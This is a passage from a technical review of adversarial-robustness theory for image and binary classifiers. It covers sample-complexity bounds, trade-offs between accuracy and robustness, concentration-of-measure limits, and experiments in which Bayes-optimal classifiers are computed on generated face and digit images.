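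Any learning algorithm needs more samples to withstand an attack. For budgets up to a quarter of the typical signal, averaging on the order of $r^2\sqrt n$ samples is enough. With fewer than order $r^2\sqrt n/\log n$ samples, every learning algorithm has a robust error close to one half, even if it produces non-linear classifiers. For a fixed budget, the number of samples needed therefore rises from one without an attack to roughly $\sqrt n$ with one.

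The proof compares what the learner knows with what the opponent can erase. Suppose that nature draws each entry of $\theta$ from a standard normal distribution. After $m$ samples, the learner's best estimate of an entry is a shrunken average with a typical size of

$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{\sigma^2+m}},$$

which is 0.15 for one sample and $\sigma=6.5$. Call the whole estimate $\hat\theta$. As far as the learner can tell, a new sample with label $y$ comes from a normal distribution centred on $y\hat\theta$. If no entry of $\hat\theta$ is larger than $r$, the opponent can subtract $y\hat\theta$ from the sample. New samples of both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero, and nothing that the learner has seen can separate them. To prevent this, the learner must have enough samples to make the entries of $\hat\theta$ larger than $r$, which for small $r$ means $m$ of order $r^2\sigma^2$,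 or $r^2\sqrt n$. The logarithm appears because the largest of $n$ normal entries is bigger than a typical one by a factor of about $\sqrt{2\log n}$.

This attack needs only the training samples. It applies one fixed shift per class and works against every classifier learned from those samples. Schmidt and colleagues connect this with transferability, the frequent finding that an image altered to fool one network also fools others.

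In both models the learner combines weak evidence from thousands of coordinates, and the opponent tries to cancel the evidence in each one. A bit has only two possible values, 2 apart, so the learner can still identify the original value after a small change. With normal noise every number is possible, so the learner cannot tell that the opponent has changed a 3.1 to a 2.6. Taking signs does not help. With $\sigma=6.5$ and a known pattern of +1s and −1s, about 5,610 of the 10,000 signs are correct, 610 more than half. A shift of 0.5 reverses about 300 signs in the opponent's favour, and a shift of 1 reverses all 610.

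The lower bound applies to algorithms that must work for most patterns $\theta$. Schmidt and colleagues point out that an algorithm with the right built-in assumptions about images could need fewer samples, and that the noise in real image collections may be much smaller than in their model.

### Checks on handwritten digits

MNIST digits are mostly black and white, so rounding should help with them but do little for colour photographs. Schmidt and colleagues tested this by replacing the first layer of a small MNIST network with a fixed thresholding layer. The layer has two outputs per pixel. One is zero unless the pixel is brighter than $r$, and the other is zero unless it is brighter than $1-r$. With this layer, the network needed far fewer training pictures to reach a given accuracy under attack. For changes of up to 0.1, ordinary training plus the layer gave nearly the best robustness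 then known, without any attacked pictures in training. On CIFAR-10's colour photographs, the layer made no significant difference.

The original network could have learned such filters itself, and the fixed layer only reduces what the network can compute. The gain therefore comes from knowledge about the data that the network would otherwise have to learn from samples.

Schmidt and colleagues trained networks without the layer on subsets of different sizes. These networks always needed many more pictures to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach it without one. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off long before robust accuracy did. Their CIFAR-10 network correctly classified almost all of its training pictures under attack but only 47% of new ones. That was the best published figure in 2018 and is long out of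 date. For changes of up to 8/255, *Auto-ART* (2026) gives 70.69% for a 2023 network, which *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) places only fifth on the same public leaderboard.

The theory also sets a limit for MNIST. With a change of 0.5, the opponent can turn every pixel mid-grey, so all digits look the same and any classifier is right about one time in ten. Shaeiri and colleagues tried to train networks to withstand changes close to this limit. Ordinary adversarial training, which fits the network to attacked pictures, failed for changes above about 0.35, but it worked when they started from a network that already withstood changes of 0.3. After five more passes through the training pictures, with changes of up to 0.4, the network classified 98% of unaltered digits correctly and 90% under attack. A network trained only on changes of up to 0.3 classified 15% correctly when attacked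 with changes of up to 0.4.

The same procedure also appeared to work at 0.5, although it cannot work there. The resulting network had 80% accuracy against the attack used in its training, but the same attack with 1,000 smaller steps reduced this to 30%. An attack that followed the exact gradient, instead of only its sign, for 2,000 steps reduced it to between 14% and 20%. The network trained at 0.4 remained robust to both stronger attacks. When Shaeiri and colleagues retrained at 0.5 with a finer attack, the loss on the training pictures doubled and the apparent robustness largely disappeared.

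The plots suggest that the loss of the 0.5 network changes abruptly from point to point, so a coarse gradient search misses the harmful changes. The 80% was obviously wrong only because the ceiling was known in advance, and nobody knows the ceiling for photographs.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

In the two-pattern model, all informative coordinates are equally reliable. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) instead combines one strong coordinate with many weak ones. The strong coordinate equals the label $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each weak coordinate is $y\mu$ plus normal noise of standard deviation 1, as in the model of Delgosha and colleagues, with $\mu$ again shrinking like $1/\sqrt n$.

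With $p=0.95$ and 10,000 weak coordinates with $\mu=0.03$, the sign of one weak coordinate is right 51.2% of the time, but the sign of their sum is right 99.87% of the time. The sum is therefore more accurate than the strong coordinate, which is right 95% of the time. An opponent who can change every coordinate by up to $2\mu=0.06$ can shift each weak coordinate's average from $y\mu$ to $-y\mu$, which gives it exactly the distribution it has under the other label. The sign of the sum is then wrong 99.87% of the time. The strong coordinate's two values are 2 apart, so a change of 0.06 cannot affect a classifier that uses only its sign.

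Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier of any kind can have it both ways. If the ordinary error is at most $\delta$ and the opponent's budget is at least $2\mu$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p=0.95$ the right-hand side is $19\delta$. A classifier that is 99% accurate without an attack is therefore at most 19% accurate under one, and a classifier that is 96% accurate without an attack is at most 76% accurate under one. A classifier that reads only the strong coordinate is 95% accurate with or without an attack, which is the most the bound allows at that accuracy. The Bayes-optimal classifier uses all the coordinates and, by direct calculation, has an error of 0.05%, so it is at most 1% accurate under attack.

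The proof uses samples where the strong coordinate points to one label and the weak ones point to the other. Without an attack, this happens when the strong coordinate is wrong and the weak ones give the correct label, but under the attack it happens when the strong coordinate is right. These samples have the same distribution in both cases, so a classifier must treat them alike.

Let $v$ be the share of conflicts in which the classifier follows the strong coordinate, and $u$ the share of the remaining samples in which it contradicts all the evidence. Its ordinary error is $pu+(1-p)v$, and its accuracy under the attack is $pv+(1-p)u$. For a given ordinary error $\delta$, accuracy under the attack is highest when $u=0$ and all the errors occur on conflicts, so that $v=\delta/(1-p)$. Substituting these values into the formula for accuracy under the attack gives the bound.

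Ordinary training leads to the fragile solution. Tsipras and colleagues prove that training a soft-margin support vector machine, a standard method of fitting linear classifiers, on unaltered data gives an ordinary accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%, if $\mu\ge4/\sqrt n$ and $p\le0.975$. Training it on attacked data sets the weights of the weak coordinates to zero, and the resulting accuracy is $p$ with or without an attack.

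They found a similar pattern in a linear classifier that separates the digits 5 and 7 in MNIST, attacked with changes of up to 0.2 per pixel. After ordinary training, it classified 98.38% of the training pictures correctly, but only 13.69% under attack. After training on attacked pictures, the figures were 94.05% and 76.05%. (The paper's figures for new pictures contain an error, since the second classifier's accuracy is higher under attack than without one.) The second classifier ignored every pixel whose correlation with the label fell below a threshold. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels made the classifier even more robust than training on attacked pictures did.

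### A different opponent reverses the ranking

Against an opponent who may replace a few coordinates outright, the weak coordinates are the safer ones, provided that the classifier limits the influence of each, for example by taking a majority vote of their signs. The following errors are calculations for the same 10,000 weak coordinates with $\mu=0.03$:

| Attack | Strong coordinate alone | Majority vote of the weak signs |
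|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.8% |
| Every coordinate moved by up to 0.06 | 5% | 99.2% |
| 1 coordinate replaced | 100% | 0.9% |
| 50 coordinates replaced | 100% | 8% |
| 100 coordinates replaced | 100% | 35% |

The right defence therefore depends on the attack. FilTrun drops the strongest coordinates, while a classifier trained against small changes to every coordinate drops the weakest.

If the opponent may choose between the two attacks, every classifier has a robust error of at least one half, although for each attack alone some classifier has an error of 5% or less. Suppose a sample with label 1 is coupled with one with label −1 so that their weak coordinates differ by exactly 0.06 each. The opponent can shift the weak coordinates of the first sample to match those of the second, or replace the strong coordinate of the second to match that of the first. Both attacks produce the same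 point, so every classifier must be wrong about one of the two samples.

### How much accuracy does robustness cost?

Image networks do lose accuracy when they are trained for robustness. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared CIFAR-10 networks trained to withstand changes of 8/255 with ordinary networks of the same architecture. The robust networks were all less accurate on unaltered pictures, by 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points in directly matched pairs. In 2018, the robust network of Tsipras and colleagues was 12.6 points less accurate than their ordinary one (79.57% against 92.20%), and it withstood the attack on only 41.93% of pictures.

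Too little training data may explain part of the ordinary accuracy lost by training on attacked pictures, as the normal model would suggest, but Tsipras and colleagues found evidence against this. With few MNIST pictures, training on attacked pictures improved ordinary accuracy. The advantage disappeared as they added data, and with the full training sets, ordinary training gave higher ordinary accuracy.

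Their theorem can explain the gap only if photographs resemble its data. In their model, the attack replaces most of the evidence in the input with equally good evidence for the wrong label. For a human viewer, a change of 8/255 leaves most of the evidence in a photograph intact, which suggests that some rule is both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use faint regularities that people ignore. They add that even if a perfect rule exists, current networks may get their accuracy from such regularities and lose some of it when training makes them stop using these regularities.

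Nakkiran assumes that a robust rule exists and argues that our classifiers may be too simple to express it. Besides the rounding example, he gives one with an exponential gap in complexity. The input is a string of bits $z$ and one extra number, $r\,g(z)$, and the label is $g(z)$, where $g$ is a function that takes exponential time to compute. A simple classifier can read the label from the extra number without error. An opponent with budget $r$ can erase that number, and then the only way to find the label is to compute $g$. A classifier that computes $g$ is always right, with or without an attack, so the data impose no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. But under attack, every classifier that runs in reasonable time does about as badly as guessing. Nakkiran concedes that nature is unlikely to produce such a function, but points out that $g$ only has to be too hard for the networks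 in use.

In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) consider the opposite extreme, classifiers with no restriction on their complexity. Such a classifier is a region of the input space where the answer is 1. They compare the region of the optimal robust classifier with that of the Bayes-optimal one and measure how far apart the two can be at any point in a bounded part of the space. They define accuracy by this distance, so their result is not directly about error rates.

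The distance is provably at most a constant times $r$ if the boundary of the Bayes region is smooth, and at most a constant times $\sqrt r$ if it has corners. The proof requires the class densities to be continuous and their difference to grow at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary.

Suppose the optimal robust region extends a distance $D$ beyond the Bayes boundary. Points that far out are more likely to belong to the other class, so cutting a ball out of the protrusion gives a gain proportional to $D$ per unit of volume. The cut also creates a new boundary, and the opponent can exploit a thin layer of points around it. For a ball of radius $\rho$ in $n$ dimensions, the resulting loss is proportional to $nr/\rho$ per unit of volume. Near a corner, the ball can only be about as large as $D$, so the gain exceeds the loss once $D$ exceeds a multiple of $\sqrt{nr}$. Along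 a smooth boundary, the radius does not have to shrink with $D$, so the threshold is a multiple of $nr$. Beyond these thresholds, the cut would improve the region, which contradicts its optimality.

Points near the Bayes boundary are almost equally likely to have either label, so moving a smooth boundary by $D$ adds only about $D^2$ to the ordinary error, or $r^2$ times a constant. For a fixed distribution and a small budget, making the classifier robust therefore barely increases its ordinary error.

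The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers all classifiers, not only linear ones as Morris and colleagues describe it, but the two theorems do not conflict. The strong coordinate takes only two values, so the model of Tsipras and colleagues also falls outside the new theorem's assumptions, though a little added noise would fix that. Morris and colleagues hold the distribution fixed and let the budget shrink, and a budget far below $\mu$ is harmless in the model of Tsipras and colleagues as well. The trade-off appears at $2\mu$, which is about $6/\sqrt n$ in the example above. At that budget, a bound proportional to $nr$ grows like $\sqrt n$ and is too weak to exclude the trade-off. The new theorem therefore does not settle whether 8/255 counts as small for images with thousands of values.

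Their guarantee for classifiers learned from samples is further from practice, because it requires on the order of $r^{-Cn}$ samples, with $C$ between 1.5 and 3. Ignoring constants, this is at least $10^{15}$ samples for ten coordinates and a budget of 0.1, and a number with nearly 7,000 digits for a CIFAR-10 picture and a budget of 8/255. Such a learner assumes almost nothing about the shape of the two classes, whereas one sample was enough in the binary model because the classes were known in advance to be two opposite patterns of bits.

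## Limits for every classifier on binary inputs

Each result so far concerns the best classifier for one kind of data. A more general kind of theorem covers every classifier and every rule for the true labels, provided that the inputs are spread out enough. It starts from the error region, the set of inputs that a classifier mislabels. Under the error-region definition of an attack, an opponent with $r$ flips succeeds on exactly the inputs within $r$ flips of this set.

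### Which errors are hardest to reach

When all 10,000-bit strings are equally likely and a classifier is wrong on about 1% of them, its vulnerability depends on where the errors lie. If they are scattered at random, a typical string has about 100 errors among the 10,000 strings one bit flip away, so one flip is practically always enough to reach an error. If the errors are the strings that begin with seven zeros (0.8% of all strings), seven flips are always enough.

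The errors are much harder to reach if they are all the strings with at most 4,883 ones, which make up 0.99% of the total. This set is a Hamming ball, meaning all strings within a given Hamming distance of some centre, here the string of 10,000 zeros. Outside the ball, only the strings with exactly 4,884 ones are one flip from an error, and they make up 0.05% of the total.

The ball grows slowly because its strings share their outside neighbours. A string with 4,883 ones has 5,117 neighbours outside the ball, but each of these is also a neighbour of 4,883 other strings in the ball. The new layer is therefore only 1.05 times as large as the ball's outermost layer. Harper proved in 1966 that no set of the same size grows by less. A ball that has grown by one flip is still a ball, so the same argument applies to every further flip.

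Diochnos and colleagues used this result to derive a limit on how robust classifiers can be. The number of ones in a random string of 10,000 bits averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. Suppose a classifier's errors form a ball containing every string with at most 4,883 ones, 117 below the average. An opponent can then reach an error from half of all strings with 117 flips, and from 99% of them with 233. If the same number of errors were arranged differently, the same number of flips would reach an error from at least as many strings.

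For large $n$, the number of flips that is enough to raise the error from $E$ to $E'$ is about

$$r\approx\frac{\sqrt n}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(E')-\Phi^{-1}(E)\right).$$

Going from 1% to 50% therefore takes at most about $1.17\sqrt n$ flips, and going from 1% to 99% takes at most about $2.34\sqrt n$. A cruder argument gives bounds of $1.52\sqrt n$ and $3.04\sqrt n$ for every $n$. For $n = 10{,}000$, the $1.17\sqrt n$ bound is 117 flips, which is small compared with the roughly 5,000 places where two random strings of that length differ.

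Greater accuracy helps surprisingly little. The formula gives these limits for 10,000 bits:

| Error without attack | Flips that raise it to 50% | Flips that raise it to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 82 | 199 |
| 1% | 117 | 233 |
| 0.1% | 155 | 271 |
| One in a million | 238 | 354 |

Almost all inputs lie close to any set of non-negligible probability, a property called concentration of measure. The limits describe the best case for a classifier, and an opponent can usually reach ordinary mistakes with fewer flips. Suppose the true label is 1 when a string has at least 5,001 ones, and a classifier sets its threshold one too high. It errs only on strings with exactly 5,001 ones, which are 0.8% of the total. But the opponent can reach these strings from those with more ones or fewer, and 34 flips are enough for half of all strings. The general limit for the same error rate is 120 flips.

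### Independent coordinates of any kind

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the result from uniform bits to every product distribution, meaning any distribution with independent coordinates. The coordinates may have different distributions and need not be bits.

These limits rely on a bound by Talagrand (1995). If a classifier errs with probability $\varepsilon$, at most a fraction $e^{-r^2/n}/\varepsilon$ of inputs are more than $r$ coordinate changes away from an error. With 10,000 coordinates and an error rate of 1%, an adversary can make the classifier fail on 99% of inputs with 304 changes, while 233 are enough for uniform bits.

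There is also a limit on the average number of changes, with a very short proof. Let $D(x)$ be the smallest number of coordinates that the opponent must change to move $x$ into the error region, and let $a$ be its average. Changing one coordinate of $x$ changes $D(x)$ by at most 1. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's inequality from sums to any function with this property, gives

$$P\big(D(x)\le a-s\big)\le e^{-2s^2/n}.$$

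Now put $s=a$. The left-hand side becomes the probability that $D(x)=0$, which is the probability $\varepsilon$ of the error region. So $\varepsilon\le e^{-2a^2/n}$, and rearranging gives

$$a\le\sqrt{\frac n2\ln\frac1\varepsilon}.$$

With 10,000 coordinates and an error of 1%, a classifier fails after at most 152 changes on average. The bound depends on the error only through its logarithm, so even a classifier with an error of $10^{-100}$ would fail after at most 1,073 changes on average, or about 11% of the input.

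The existence of a nearby error doesn't mean that an opponent can find it. Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, gave an algorithm that finds an error at a distance within a constant factor of the best possible general bound. It goes through the coordinates in order and replaces a value when doing so sufficiently raises the chance of ending in the error region. It needs samples from the distribution and a way to test whether a given input is in the region. Its running time is polynomial in $n$ and $1/\varepsilon$, so very rare errors are slow to find.

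They also prove that two simpler kinds of search need exponentially many test inputs. One chooses all its test inputs in advance, and the other tests only inputs within the distance from the original allowed for the answer. An efficient search must therefore also test inputs beyond that distance.

A coordinate can be anything, including a training example. Mahloujifar and colleagues use this to bound the number of training examples an attacker needs to replace. Suppose a deterministic learning algorithm, given 50,000 random examples, has a 1% chance of producing a classifier worse than some chosen standard. By their theorem, an attacker who sees the whole training set can make this happen every time by replacing an average of 339 examples with correctly labelled ones.

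### How close the majority vote comes to the limit

The two-pattern data do not have a product distribution, because the informative bits all depend on the label. Within one class the bits are independent, so the average-distance bound applies to each class separately. The error region for a class is the set of strings that the classifier assigns to the other class, in line with the corrupted-instance definition. By the coupling of the two classes, uninformative coordinates cannot lower the robust error, so we need only consider classifiers that read the $k$ informative bits, and $k$ replaces $n$.

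If a classifier errs on a share $\varepsilon$ of a class, an opponent therefore needs at most $\sqrt{(k/2)\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$ flips on average. When $\varepsilon$ equals Hoeffding's bound on the Bayes error, $\exp(-2kt^2)$, this limit is exactly $kt$, which is about the number of flips the majority vote withstands. The true Bayes error is smaller than this bound, so the actual limit is somewhat higher than $kt$.

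For $k=1001$ and $t=0.1$, the Bayes error is $8\times10^{-11}$. No classifier with that error in each class can withstand more than 108 flips on average, about 8% more than the majority vote's 100.

The bound is looser when the error is larger. For $k=10{,}000$ and $t=0.01$, it gives 138 flips, against $kt=100$ for the majority vote. The theorem for uniform bits gives a tighter bound here. It doesn't strictly apply, but a bit that is right 51% of the time is almost a fair coin. For the majority vote's error of 2.28%, the theorem gives 100 flips to reach 50% error, so the majority vote is about as robust as any classifier with its error rate could be on nearly uniform bits.

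The bound never becomes tight when the bits are more reliable. At $t=0.4$ it is at least 26% above $kt$ for every $k$, because McDiarmid's inequality allows each coordinate to vary as much as a fair coin, and a bit that is right 90% of the time varies much less.

### Classifiers without errors

All these theorems require the classifier to have some initial error. A classifier that is always right, such as one that computes parity when the true label is parity, has no error region for an adversary to reach.

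Under the prediction-change definition, the same argument applies even to a perfect classifier. Suppose a classifier answers 1 on half of all strings of 10,000 uniform bits and 0 on the other half. Each half has probability 50%, so 99% of all strings are within 117 flips of it. At least 98% of strings are therefore within 117 flips of a string with the opposite answer. If the classifier is perfect, the true label changes along with the answer.

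A learner can sometimes find a perfect classifier when the true label follows a simple rule, such as the monotone conjunctions that Diochnos and colleagues used to compare the three definitions. A monotone conjunction that requires $k$ bits to be on outputs 1 on a fraction $2^{-k}$ of uniformly random strings.

If the learned rule requires $b$ bits, an opponent needs $b/2+2^{-b}$ flips on average to change the rule's answer. Under the corrupted-instance definition, the average is between $b/4$ and $b+\tfrac12$. Under the error-region definition, the average is at most $\min(b,k)+1$ if the learned rule is not exactly right. The total number of bits, $n$, does not appear in any of these results.

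Diochnos and colleagues compared two learners on strings of 100 bits. FIND-S starts with a rule that requires all 100 bits to be 1, then drops every bit that is 0 in at least one training example with label 1. The swapping algorithm repeatedly adds, drops or exchanges a bit when that improves accuracy, and never requires more than eight bits. The table omits the corrupted-instance results because they were almost identical to the prediction-change results.

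| Bits in the true rule | Learner | Bits in the learned rule | Average flips, prediction change | Average flips, error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Either | The same 8 | 4 | No number is enough |
| 50 | FIND-S | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| 50 | Swapping | 8 | 4 | 4 |

For a true rule of 50 bits, a string with label 1 turns up about once in $10^{15}$ samples. FIND-S trained on only 7,232 samples, so it never dropped a bit. Its rule is useless for recognizing label 1, but it is almost always right because the true label is almost always 0. Under the error-region definition, as in the earlier example with a two-bit rule, the opponent only has to turn on the bits of the true rule that are off, about 25.

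The swapping algorithm's rule errs on about 0.4% of strings, those in which eight particular bits are on. For a classifier with that error rate on 100 bits, the general limit is 13 flips to raise it to 50%. This rule fails after only about four flips on average because its errors, like the strings beginning with seven zeros, are easy to reach from any string.

### Learning a rule well enough to withstand flips

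The number of random samples may limit a learner before concentration does. Gourdeau and colleagues studied learning conjunctions under the error-region definition, with uniform bits and at most polynomially many samples in $n$. They showed that robust learning is possible against a number of flips proportional to $\log n$, but impossible against any number that grows faster.

Suppose there are 10,000 bits, and the true rule is one of two conjunctions, each requiring its own 40 bits to be 1. The probability that either rule outputs 1 on any of a billion random strings is about 0.2%. The samples almost certainly all have label 0, so the learner can't tell from them which rule is true.

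An opponent with 20 flips can often make the two rules disagree. A string usually has about 20 of a rule's 40 bits on, and if at least 20 are on, the opponent can turn on the rest, so that rule answers 1 while the other still answers 0. By direct calculation, the opponent can do this to 81% of strings. Any classifier's answer on such an altered string is wrong under at least one of the two rules, so its robust error, averaged over the two, is at least 40%.

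This takes far fewer flips than the general limit of 117, because that limit is for the best possible arrangement of errors, and here the learner has no way to choose a good one.

Short rules don't cause this problem. A rule with 13 bits, about the base-2 logarithm of 10,000, outputs 1 on one string in 8,192. Half a million samples contain about 61 such strings, which is almost certainly enough for the learner to eliminate every bit that the rule doesn't require, find the exact rule and make no errors. If the rule is much longer than the budget, the opponent can rarely turn on all the missing bits, so a learner that misses some of the rule's details loses little accuracy.

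Gourdeau and colleagues prove the positive result for a wider family of distributions, in which flipping one bit changes a string's probability by at most a constant factor. Some such restriction is necessary. Suppose two bits are equal in every sample and the label copies one of them. A learner can't tell which one from any number of samples, and flipping either bit makes the two possible rules disagree. Gourdeau and colleagues extend this example to every class of rules that isn't trivially small.

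These impossibility results apply to learners that receive random samples. A learner that can ask for the label of any string can identify a conjunction exactly with one query per bit. For each bit, it queries the string that has a 0 at that bit and ones everywhere else, and the label is 0 only if the conjunction requires that bit.

Positive results also exist for rules that weigh many coordinates, at least for real-valued data. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) gives an algorithm for a family of distributions that includes the normal. Its classifier's error is within about $\varepsilon$ of the best linear rule's, and an l2 change of length $r$ can alter its answer on only a share of inputs proportional to $r+\varepsilon$. The number of samples the algorithm needs grows like $n$ to a power of roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$, which is far too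 many for images.

### Inputs that are not spread out

The theorems also assume spread-out inputs, which the two-pattern model doesn't always provide. With $k=10{,}000$ and $t=0.1$, samples of one class have about 6,000 votes for label 1, and samples of the other have about 4,000. If the true label of a string is that of the nearer pattern, a classifier that always answers 1 is wrong on half of the samples. On uniform bits, 117 flips would raise that error from 50% to 99%. In the two-pattern model, it stays at 50% until the opponent can make nearly 1,000 flips, because the two classes are far apart with almost no samples between them.

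Images could be like either case. Diochnos and colleagues state that their theorem does not cover distributions that generate images, and regard it as a first step. For images, vulnerability depends on how fast a set of errors grows when we add every image within the attack budget of that set, and we can estimate this growth from samples.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated the limit that concentration imposes for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They looked for the set that contains at least a given share of the pictures, such as 5%, and gains the fewest pictures when expanded to include everything within the allowed change. They could not search all sets, so they searched a restricted family. For l-infinity changes, they covered dense clusters of pictures with boxes and took everything outside the boxes as the error region. Another set might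 expand even less, so their estimates can only overstate the limit.

They then matched the size of the region to the ordinary error of a well-known robust CIFAR-10 network, which was 12.70%. A region containing 14.22% of the pictures grew to 29.21% under changes of up to 8/255, while the attack on the network succeeded on 52.96% of pictures. The gap was much smaller on MNIST with changes of up to 0.3, where the region grew to 8.28% and the attack succeeded on 10.70%. This suggested that the MNIST network was already close to the limit.

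A better search contradicted that suggestion. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched over half-spaces, which consist of everything on one side of a flat boundary. They first tested their method and the older one on normally distributed data with 784 independent coordinates, for which they could prove that a region containing 5% of the probability grows to at least 26% under a change of one standard deviation. Their method found a region that grew to 26.4%, while the best region from the older method grew to 89.8%.

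On pictures, the two methods gave the following results for data not used in the search:

| Pictures | Largest change per value | Growth of the region, boxes | Growth of the region, half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.2% to 7.2% | 1.3% to 1.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.3 | 6.1% to 17.5% | 5.2% to 8.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.01 | 8.8% to 10.2% | 5.2% to 5.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.9% to 18.1% | 5.2% to 6.3% |
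| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5.3% to 28.8% | 5.2% to 7.3% |

So concentration does not prevent a CIFAR-10 classifier with an ordinary error of 5.2% from having a robust error of only 6.3%. The strong 2023 network tested in *Auto-ART* has a robust error of about 29%. Concentration therefore explains very little of these networks' vulnerability to small changes to every value. Neither study measured Hamming distance, so their figures don't establish whether the same is true for attacks that change a few pixels by any amount.

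The low limit also doesn't guarantee that anyone can train such a classifier. Prescott and colleagues describe one that gives the true label everywhere outside the half-space and a wrong label inside it. Building it would require already knowing the true label of every picture.

Their search also ignores the labels. A half-space can cut off a set of clear pictures, but a real classifier would probably make most of its mistakes on ambiguous ones, which may lie closer to the rest. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) therefore requires the labels in the region to have at least a set level of uncertainty. This rules out some sets, so the least possible growth either stays the same or rises, and a rise makes the limit stricter.

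## Image sets whose optimal classifier can be computed

Concentration of measure does not rule out CIFAR-10 classifiers far more robust than any that exist. So either the best classifier for photographs is fragile for some other reason, or training fails to find a robust one. Since nobody knows the distribution of photographs, Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, generated realistic images from a known distribution. This let them compute the Bayes-optimal classifier, attack it, and compare it with networks trained on the same images.

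### Drawing pictures from a known distribution

Their model is a mixture of factor analysers. A single factor analyser describes a family of similar pictures by an average picture, a short list of directions in which the pictures vary, and a little independent noise in every pixel value. To draw a picture, a computer takes the average $\mu$, adds a random amount of each direction, and adds the noise:

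$$x=\mu+Az+\text{noise}.$$

The columns of $A$ are the directions, and the entries of $z$ are the random, normally distributed amounts. With three pixels and two directions, the pictures would form a slightly fuzzy flat sheet in three-dimensional space. A real class of pictures is curved, so the model covers it with many flat sheets and picks one at random for each picture it generates. The probability density of any picture then has an explicit formula, unlike in most modern image generators.

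Richardson and Weiss fitted one mixture to each class in fifteen two-class tasks. Twelve tasks came from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" or "eyeglasses", and three from pairs of MNIST digits. The face models had ten directions per sheet and about one sheet per thousand photographs. The digit models had six directions per sheet and 25 sheets per class. They then drew new training and test pictures from the fitted models. These pictures are somewhat blurred but clearly show faces and digits. The Bayes-optimal classifier, which compares the two densities, classifies almost all of them correctly.

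### Two strips: a robust optimum and a fragile one

Suppose a picture has only two pixel values, $u$ and $v$. In both classes $u$ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so it does not help tell them apart. The value $v$ has standard deviation 0.01 in both classes, with mean 0 in class 1 and mean 2 in class 2. The classes form two thin parallel strips. The Bayes-optimal boundary is halfway between them, at $v=1$, and an attacker must move a typical picture by about 1 to cross it.

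The general theorem for mixtures assumes that all sheets have equal noise and an equal spread along their directions, and that the sheets within a class are well separated. As the noise shrinks, the Bayes-optimal classifier picks the class of the nearest sheet. A change of length $\delta$ alters the distance to any sheet by at most $\delta$. So if the smallest gap between sheets of opposite classes is $d$, no change shorter than $d/2$ can fool the classifier for almost every picture. The two-pattern model has the same rule, with patterns in place of sheets.

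If $v$ instead has a standard deviation of 1 in class 2 and class 1 is unchanged, a picture with $v=0.05$ is five standard deviations from the middle of class 1 but only about two from the middle of class 2, so class 2 is far more likely. The Bayes-optimal classifier chooses class 1 only when $v$ lies between about −0.037 and 0.036. Its error is 0.2%, but a change of 0.037 is enough to make it misclassify any class-1 picture it gets right. Richardson and Weiss prove that, as the narrow class gets narrower, almost all of its pictures become arbitrarily close to the boundary. If every sheet of each class has a partner in the other class with this mismatch in width, the same holds for almost all pictures.

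They prove a similar result for discrete features, including bits. Suppose a pixel is white in one in a billion class-1 pictures and in 10% of class-2 pictures. Turning it white adds about 18.5 to the log-odds (natural log) of class 2. That is enough to outweigh a lead of 45 bits for class 1, if each bit indicates the right class 60% of the time.

The Bayes-optimal classifier can be this fragile even when another classifier for the same task is robust. In the lopsided example, a classifier could answer 1 whenever $v$ is between −0.14 and 0.14. By direct calculation, its ordinary error is 0.8%, compared with 0.2% for the Bayes-optimal classifier, but its robust error against changes of up to 0.1 is 1.3%, compared with 51%.

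The number of coordinates does not appear in either theorem, and Richardson and Weiss conclude that high dimension is neither necessary nor sufficient for vulnerability. This is correct, but a guarantee of $d/2$ is weak when $d$ is small, and it can be tiny compared with the noise, as with many weak bits. If two round normal clouds in 49,152 dimensions have centres ten standard deviations apart, the optimal classifier withstands changes of nearly five standard deviations, which is about 2% of the length of the noise in a typical sample. Whether the gap between classes of pictures is large has to be measured.

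### Networks miss the robust optimum

Richardson and Weiss set the noise to 0.01 in every sheet to make the optimal classifier robust. To make it fragile, they added an outlier cloud with noise of 0.5 to each class, near the overall average image. They then searched for the smallest l2 change that altered each classifier's prediction, with no limit on its size. For faces, they judged changes with an average length below 1.5 to be almost invisible and changes of around 3 to be clearly visible.

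On the lopsided sets, the average size of a successful change against the optimal classifier was 0.9 for male against female faces, 0.8 for smiling and 0.5 for the digits 0 and 6. On the symmetric sets, it was 3.3, 3.1 and 3.0. The symmetric figures don't depend only on the quality of the search, because the theorem predicts a change of half the average distance from a picture to the nearest sheet of the other class. In the male/female set that distance was 6.2, so the predicted change is 3.1, close to the measured 3.3.

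They trained three kinds of classifier on the symmetric sets. One was a convolutional network, the standard type for images. Another was a linear support vector machine. The last was a kernel support vector machine, which compares a new picture with stored training pictures and gives the closer ones more influence. The average length of a successful change was as follows:

| Task (symmetric sets) | Bayes-optimal | Convolutional network | Linear machine | Kernel machine |
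|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy make-up | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
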